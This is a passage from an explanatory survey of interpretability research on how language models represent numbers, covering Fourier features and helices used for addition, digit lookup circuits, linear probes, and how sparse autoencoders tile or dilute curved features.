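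Cacioli considers digit structure real but secondary, because digit count explained only 8–15% of the variation in distances between representations, far less than the logarithm did. But digit count separates 7 from 70 and 700 but not 347 from 348, so the comparison doesn't test for circles like those of Levy and Geva. A model can also rely heavily on directions that account for little of the variance.

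### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied a Fourier transform to the number vectors of GPT-2 XL. The transform measures how strongly the vectors oscillate at each period as the number increases. The spectrum had spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The wave of period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and all four waves depend only on the last digit.

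A one-hot code is a full set of waves viewed along different axes, an equivalence that *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) also uses to analyse addition that wraps around. Ten one-hot features for the last digit would therefore give spikes of equal height at periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues list no spike at 3.33, so the vectors seem to favour some waves over others.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of new sums right. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised those of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. To test whether the model needs both, the researchers removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the layers' effects on these scores. They did this for the attention layers and for the MLP layers, which consist of threshold units.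 The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Attention contributes most to getting the last digit right, but the MLP layers must also contribute, since removing the fast waves from both worsens performance far more than removing them from attention alone.

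The structure came from training on ordinary text, not from training on addition. A GPT-2 XL trained only on these sums had no spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained the same way, but 100% when it started with fixed number vectors from a pre-trained model.

### Adding 36 and 59 on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a graded feature for the size of the number. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the largest principal component of the numbers from 0 to 99 is roughly a straight line. They therefore modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of

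$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

They call this shape a generalised helix. It has nine terms, but the sine term with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the numbers occupy eight dimensions. One-hot features for the same 100 numbers would take 100 dimensions.

To add two numbers, the network can add their angles on each circle and their positions on the line.

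| Part of the code | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |
| Size | 36 | 59 | 95 | About 95 |

To turn these angles into an answer, the network could score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum on each circle.

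| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The closest numbers, 94 and 96, score far below 95, which is the advantage over a scalar code. The circles can't separate 95 from 195, but even a very rough estimate of the number's size can. The numbers most easily confused with 95 are 85 and 105, because only the circle of period 100 separates them from it. GPT-J's circles get larger with the period, which helps separate these numbers.

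When Zhou and colleagues tested addition, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and all of GPT-4's were off by a multiple of 10. This is consistent with the models representing numbers on circles, but a model that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would make the same errors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix more directly. They changed the first number in a sum, replaced the new number's activation vector with the helix point for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. In the best layer, the helix point raised it by 7.21, and the original number's actual vector raised it by 8.34. The four circles without the size term raised it by 6.83, nine principal components by 6.13, and a smooth polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect.

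The fast waves matter less for other tasks. When the model had to divide by 5 and round down, the polynomial did as well as the helix, and the principal components did better than both. The principal components also did better than the helix when the model had to multiply by 1.5, so the number vectors probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix point for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The middle step is still unclear. Adding two angles requires products, since

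$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the model computes them. They also mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which many neurons each apply a simple rule of thumb and no single algorithm does the addition.

### Lookup tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku through the latents of a dictionary and found two parallel paths. In the first, latents for rough sizes lead to a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a latent for sums near 92. In the second, latents for the last digits lead to a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a latent for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

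The latent for 6 and 9 works like one entry in an addition table. A network that gave every pair of two-digit numbers its own feature, as in the earlier section on one-hot codes, would need about 10,000 features. A full table for last digits alone has 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter. The rough path can use broad, overlapping ranges because it only has to be accurate to within about 4.

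The same latent is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where an interval of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and should therefore end at minute 45. It is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume, 1959, ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

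This circuit has both dedicated features for exact last digits and graded ones for rough size. It may look like a rival to the circles, but a lookup table can take circles as input. A single ReLU unit can compute

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(36^\circ(a-6)) + \cos(36^\circ(b-9)) - 1.9\big),$$

which is positive only if $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9. With 100 such units, a network could look up the angle of the sum without multiplying anything. That could be the step missing from the account of GPT-J, though nobody has shown that GPT-J works this way. The dedicated latents could also be the dictionary's way of dividing up a circle, since a dictionary describes everything in terms of separate units.

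### Spikes without readable digits

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and older word vectors such as GloVe. Even the counts of each number in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. So a spike can appear without a model having learned anything about arithmetic.

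To test whether the spikes indicate that remainders can be read from token vectors, they trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by $T$ from its token vector. For $T=10$, the remainder is the last digit. Their score, $\kappa$, rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For $T=10$, the transformer reached $\kappa = 85$, an accuracy of about 87%, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, reached $\kappa = 78$. An LSTM stayed at chance, although its waves of period 10 were stronger than the transformer's.

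The probes did better than chance on numbers left out of their training data. They could not have done so if every number still had its own unrelated direction, so the transformer's representation of numbers had become very different from its initial one-hot code.

It doesn't seem to have replaced that code with ten equal features for the last digit either, because the vectors represent parity more strongly than such features would. A probe distinguished odd from even numbers with 98% accuracy. With ten equal features and the same amount of noise in every direction, a probe that got the last digit right 87% of the time would get parity right only about 81% of the time, because it would have to add up five noisy features for odd and five for even.

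Fu and colleagues explain the gap between spikes and probes with a theorem. Let $\mu_r$ be the average vector of all numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all $N$ numbers. The total power $\Phi_T$ of the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers then satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r - \mu\|^2.$$

The power depends on how far apart the class averages are, but not on how widely the numbers in each class scatter around their average. The first part of the theorem is that no linear probe can beat chance when the power is zero. The second is that the vectors' power can be arbitrarily large while every linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance.

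The first part, that waves are necessary, holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe used in these experiments, but not for every linear classifier. When the odd and even numbers have the same average, logistic regression's best fit on the training data ignores the input. But suppose 0, 2 and 4 are all at position 0 on a line, 1 and 3 are at −1, and 5 is at 2. The even and the odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet a classifier that calls everything below −0.5 odd and the rest even gets five of the six right.

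The proof of the second part places the numbers on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor.$$

With $T=10$, $A=1$ and $B=10$, this is the scalar code $e(n)=n$. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten stretches, but the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so the classifier's accuracy on the numbers from 0 to 999 is at most 10.9%. The code still has power at period 10, but there is no visible spike because a straight line has similar power at neighbouring periods. With $A=5$ and $B=31$, there is a visible spike, and the classifier does no better.

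The LSTM fails for a related reason. Its periodic signal lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also vary widely. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, reduced this problem and raised $\kappa$ from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for parity.

### What makes the digits readable

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and removed particular kinds of information from the training text. The spikes remained after every change, but the last digit became harder to read.

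| Training text | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to each other | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to each other | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No numbers visible to each other | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, same frequencies | Chance |

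Nearby numbers in the text and the surrounding words both help, but no single source explains all of the result. Word2vec, trained on the original text, reached 29.3. In the swapped text, the words no longer fit the numbers, but sequences such as 10, 20, 30 remain and are enough to beat chance.

The transformer in the last row of the table had the same width, number of tokens and frequencies as the original, but it learned no readable digits. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't produce the digit structure by itself. The statistics of the text can't either, since the LSTM was trained on the original text and didn't learn that structure.

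The result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns training errors into weight changes. The transformer reached 85.4 with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. For Mamba-2, AdamW was slightly better.

In larger pre-trained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), probes read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, probes were near chance on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, but they scored 84 on DeepSeek-V3, and 92 for division by 9. Remainders for 7 and 9 can't be read directly from decimal digits, so a code made only of separate decimal digits can't explain the DeepSeek result.

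Readable digits may help with arithmetic. The transformer trained on the original text learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the second model also could not learn other things about numbers from its text, such as their size.

### Training on addition alone

Networks trained only on addition can also develop digit structure if the tokenization requires it. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. To produce each token of the answer, the network has to add two three-digit numbers, sometimes with a carry, and drop any thousands digit. Under both optimizers, the probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

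When each of the two numbers and their sum fitted into a single token, the digits could not be read from the model's representations. The sums never wrapped around as they do in modular arithmetic, and any periodic features that appeared depended on the optimizer and the random starting weights. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2 XL only on addition.

The base of the written numbers also determines which remainders a network learns. After training in base 15, probes could read the remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, they did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 16, unlike 10 or 15, isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor. That can't be the whole explanation, because in base 16, too, the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the two numbers.

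Tasks that wrap around therefore seem to push networks towards circles, and decimal notation makes many tasks wrap around. Llama uses the same waves outside plain addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), probes learned waves with periods from 2 to 100 from sums, and editing those waves also changed Llama's answers to questions about cyclic quantities.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. Keeping only the average and five waves in the MLP activations preserved the solution, and the networks needed those waves to perform well. Some of the networks also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. That task depends on numerical order and doesn't wrap around, so the same waves aren't expected there, and the paper applies the test only to addition.

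## What sparse autoencoders report about a quantity

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have dedicated features for last digits and for ranges of character counts, but researchers found both by looking at the latents of a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder trained on a smooth curve also learns latents for short stretches of it, so latents like these can come from the dictionary method as well as from the model.

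### Why one curve becomes many latents

A common loss for a sparse autoencoder adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the latents' total activity:

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders with this loss on points from a circle of radius 1. Two dimensions are enough to describe the circle, but autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided it into shorter and shorter arcs, a pattern called tiling. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them.

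When latents are closer together, reconstructing the points between them takes less total activity. If the dictionary reconstructs every point exactly from the two nearest latents, a point halfway between two latents 90° apart needs 0.71 of each, a total activity of 1.41. If the latents are only 15° apart, it needs 0.50 of each, a total of 1.01. The third column of the table gives the average total activity over the whole circle.

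| Latents | Share of the circle where each is active | Average total activity | Squared error if only one latent may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1/12 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

The loss is lower in the larger dictionaries because the latents point more directly at the data. Each latent is also active less often, but this doesn't lower the loss by itself, because two latents are still active at every point. Other autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their total activity. If the limit leaves only one latent for the circle, shorter arcs reduce the reconstruction error, as the last column shows.

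*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to an ideal dictionary with unlimited latents. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on a data point, a single latent pointing straight at it could replace them with less total activity. The ideal dictionary therefore has one latent for every direction in which there is data, except for points too close to the dictionary's constant vector to be worth encoding. If each of the 150 character counts had one fixed vector, 150 latents would be enough. But real activation vectors also vary with the rest of the text, so latents could keep splitting well beyond that number.

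For data on a straight line, by contrast, Dorrell proves that an ideal dictionary needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions. A dictionary with many latents for a quantity is therefore some evidence against a pure scalar code. It doesn't help distinguish a curve from a one-hot code, because a large enough ideal dictionary would split either into one latent per value.

The same theory explains two well-known patterns in dictionaries. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a large dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. In absorption, a broad latent unexpectedly fails to activate on some cases because a narrower latent covers them. Dorrell shows that an ideal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. For example, it couldn't have one latent for counts from 40 to 49 and another for exactly 42, unless the first switched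 off at 42. He checked a real dictionary for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data, but he found some on French, German and code.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may contain an example of absorption. Gurnee and colleagues found latents for short, medium and long tokens, but on some common tokens none of them is active. They suspect that the latents for those particular tokens have partly absorbed the length, which anyone counting only the length latents would miss.

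### How many latents a common curve takes

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so those that tile a common curve aren't available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, training should minimise

$$p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + \dots \quad\text{with}\quad n_1 + n_2 + \dots = N.$$

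The model assumes that each latent is used for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. For a yes-or-no feature of strength 1, the first latent lowers the loss from 1 to $\lambda$, and additional latents don't lower it further. If every feature is like this, a dictionary with $N$ latents will have one for each of the $N$ most common features.

With curves and other multidimensional features, the loss can keep falling. Suppose that it falls as $n^{-\beta}$ for every feature, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation is then

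$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common features take fixed shares of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the most common feature takes about a third of all latents, and a dictionary ten times as large yields only five times as many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature had a slowly falling loss, yet a dictionary with 100 million latents yielded just 3 million features.

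A single number is unlikely to cause this problem. In the table for the circle, the total activity above the minimum of 1 falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of latents, so $\beta$ is about 2. The same holds for any smooth curve, because a short enough stretch of it is nearly straight. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, and these surfaces can take up at least 10,000 latents. So the risk comes from features with many intrinsic dimensions. Still, with a $\beta$ of 2 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the model predicts that a dictionary 100 times as large will have ten times as many latents on a common curve.

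Whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way is an open question, as Michaud and colleagues say. They estimate an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of public autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. This estimate is doubtful because the frequencies they measured fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. In their theoretical model that exponent equals $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the bad case impossible. They also caution that the frequencies of latents may not match those of the language model's features.

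They also checked the directions of the latents, since latents that tile a curve finely should have neighbours pointing in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the dictionary they examined, the neighbour of each such latent was never active. The check would only reveal very fine tiling. On the six-dimensional curve with frequencies 1, 2 and 3, neighbours among ten evenly spaced latents have a similarity of 0.27, and it takes about 55 latents for the similarity to exceed 0.97.

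Michaud and colleagues got their most reassuring result from toy data in which intensity varied, with points at distances from 0.5 to 2 from the origin. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Varying intensity is realistic, as the cone of weekdays in GPT-2 shows. But the result may depend on the type of autoencoder. If a latent with a fixed threshold is active within 30° of its direction at distance 1, it is active within 64° at distance 2 and never active at distance 0.5, so the arc it covers changes with distance. An autoencoder that keeps only the most active latents can avoid this, because scaling the input doesn't change which latents are most active. Michaud and colleagues tested two types with thresholds, but none that keeps only the most active latents.

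*The Geometric Wall* compares 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across 68 layers of two models. The curvature and intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations predicted how fast the autoencoders' error fell as their dictionaries grew, and the relationship fitted on one model carried over to the other. These are correlations for whole layers, so they don't show how many latents an autoencoder uses for any one quantity.

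### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how dictionaries divide up particular curves and surfaces. They distinguish three outcomes for a shape that occupies $k$ dimensions:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point of the shape, and their activities serve as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own patch, with little overlap, so a larger shape takes more latents even if $k$ stays the same.
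- **Dilution:** several latents are active at every point, in overlapping groups that change along the shape, and no group of $k$ latents is enough.

The limit of $k$ latents is strict. Latents can't have negative activity, so a circle around the origin takes at least three of them, although it has only two dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that, with an ideal encoder, a small enough error guarantees capture if $k$ latents span the right subspace and every two latents in the dictionary overlap by less than $1/(2k-1)$. For a six-dimensional curve, the overlap must be below about 0.09. The dictionaries they trained for a language model have 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, and even if those directions were random, the largest overlap would be about 0.10. The theorem doesn't guarantee capture in practice, though it doesn't rule it out.

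The first test used artificial data built from 48 known shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. Each shape lay in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. The dictionaries had 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. A dictionary's score measured how much of each shape could be reconstructed from the few latents that best fitted it.

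When few latents were active, unrelated shapes had to share them and were shattered, and when many were active, the dictionaries became diluted. The dictionaries captured the shapes best in between, though the best number depended on the measure. The reconstruction score peaked at about 4 active latents, while the groups of latents matched the true shapes most clearly at 8 to 16. The second range is easier to explain, since four shapes averaging 2.6 dimensions need about 10 latents in total. The dictionaries described the same shapes differently depending on how many latents the researchers allowed to be active.

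For the test on a real model, they trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 500 million tokens of text. They used five types:

- **Standard:** penalises total activity.
- **JumpReLU:** gives each latent a threshold that it must exceed to be active.
- **TopK:** keeps a fixed number of latents per token.
- **BatchTopK:** keeps a fixed number per token on average.
- **Matryoshka:** trains nested groups of latents, so that the smaller groups learn broader concepts.

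The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the quantities included temperatures, ages, years and sentence lengths. Using more latents kept improving the reconstruction of these quantities well past the number of dimensions they occupied, so Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries are diluted. Requiring positive activities could explain up to two latents per dimension, but they write that dilution often involves about ten. Their main result averages over all five types of dictionary and all the quantities, so it doesn't show whether one type came closer to capture than the others.

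For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that were active for years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. Together these latents look like a digit code, but they would also result from tiling two curves, one of them a circle with a period of ten years like those in the previous section. Llama 3 also splits a year into at least two tokens, so if the last token is a single digit, a latent for that digit may partly be responding to the token itself.

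The type of autoencoder affected the shape of the tiles. For days of the week, TopK latents covered wedges around the origin, while standard latents covered regions with straight boundaries. Across dictionaries, the latents' directions matched only weakly, but their activity patterns along a given curve matched well, so the dictionaries captured the same arrangement of values and divided it up differently.

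### Finding the latents that belong together

If a dictionary spreads a quantity over many latents, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Those who searched for circles in GPT-2 grouped latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because latents that span a subspace may be at right angles to each other, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions.

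They group latents by when they are active instead. They write $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

In this formula, $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the others. Couplings are positive in a captured shape, where the latents are active together, negative in a shattered one, where each latent excludes the others, and mixed under dilution. The method looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether a few dimensions describe each group's activity.

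On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. In Llama, the researchers took the three best latents each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active given that another is, but similarity of direction did not. This test used only nine latents, but the full method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels, along with an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

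Grouping works worst on diluted dictionaries, the kind Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. Many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings. The researchers call grouping a workaround.

### What the number of latents can show

Sparse autoencoders used 4, 8 or 24 latents for the circle in the first example, depending on dictionary size, although the data never changed. Finding 150 latents for 150 character counts would therefore not show that a model has a one-hot code, and finding ten would not show that it has ten features.

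The reconstruction is more informative. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents reconstruct far more than 7% of the variation among the average vectors for the 150 counts. They could reconstruct at most 7% if the counts had perpendicular directions.

Gurnee and colleagues think their ten latents are not just an artifact of one dictionary. In three dictionaries of different sizes, they found latents with very similar ranges, which gradually widened for longer lines. The angles between the latents' directions were also fairly consistent. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the latents, so the first one always begins at the same place. In reply to Michaud and colleagues, they conclude that larger dictionaries don't divide this curve more and more finely.

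This is good evidence that the number of tiles can stabilise. A plausible reason is that the count is noisy, so latents that separate 42 from 43 would add little. The stable ranges probably also reflect properties of the model, such as where on the curve neighbouring counts are furthest apart.

The agreement among the three dictionaries is weaker evidence that the model itself has ten parts. All three were trained on the same model, and the method could be dividing a single curve in the same way each time. A different rule for selecting the latents could also give a number other than ten. Gurnee and colleagues found three latents that are all active at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active for every line width, one mainly for wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

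### Labels, steering and the complexity tax

Researchers often label latents one at a time, from the texts that activate each one most. This can hide a quantity. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the Llama study, one latent on the temperature curve has the label "Cold weather and its effects" and another is about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but someone reading a list of them would see two topics instead of two ends of one scale.

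Steering with a single latent has a related problem. Suppose a network stores the character count on a plain circle, and a researcher tries to change it from 42 to 102 by adding the direction of a latent centred on 102. At a strength of 1, the resulting vector points to 72 and has 62% of the normal length. At a strength of 10, it points to about 100 but is nine times the normal length. To move along the circle, the researcher also has to switch off the latents that were active at 42, much as the experiment on citations of *Polymer* replaced one latent with another.

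Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing one curve as many parts. If ten latents for the count interact with ten for the line width, there are 100 connections to explain. Described in terms of the curves, a boundary head performs a single rotation. Both descriptions can be true, but the second is much easier to understand and check.

Gurnee and colleagues probably wouldn't have found the curves without the latents, however. They first studied line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They began by looking for a single direction, and didn't know that they had to distinguish the count from the width, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. They used the dictionary to find the right quantities and places. Even then, dozens of latents all seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers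 tested them on text wrapped at known widths. Drawing the curve also requires knowing which quantity to average over, which is easy for character counts but much harder for a concept that nobody has thought to measure.

### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Several recent methods try to avoid splitting a quantity across many latents by changing the dictionary's basic unit. A block-sparse featurizer replaces each latent's single direction with a small group of directions, and its single activation with a list of coordinates. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a block has to be active or inactive as a whole, because if its coordinates could activate separately, they would just be ordinary latents.

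Applying the penalty to blocks removes the advantage of tiling. If the penalty depends on the length of a block's coordinate vector, one two-dimensional block can represent every point on the circle with a penalty of exactly 1. With ordinary latents, the penalty only approaches 1 as their number grows. If the penalty counts active blocks, it is also 1 for every point on the circle.

The results so far are mixed. In robot models, the block method recovered features for task progress, among other things, and described the geometry better than ordinary autoencoders. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) confirms that blocks can recover whole curves and surfaces, whereas ordinary latents each cover only a piece. It also finds that features still split across several blocks, even when the data contain no correlations that would encourage this. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*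 (2026) adds information about objects in images to the training. Its 75 groups had more coherent meanings than those of three other methods, but they stand for things such as baseball gloves, so the result is little evidence of how networks represent numbers.

Block size is also hard to choose. A six-dimensional curve for character counts doesn't fit into a block of three, and a block of six has room for several unrelated scalars. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tried mixing blocks of different sizes, but features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead starts with wide blocks and adds a penalty that shrinks the directions a block doesn't need. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best solution recovers a feature's subspace in a single block.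 Even a perfect block identifies only the subspace, so researchers would still have to plot the coordinates within it to see whether the values form a curve.
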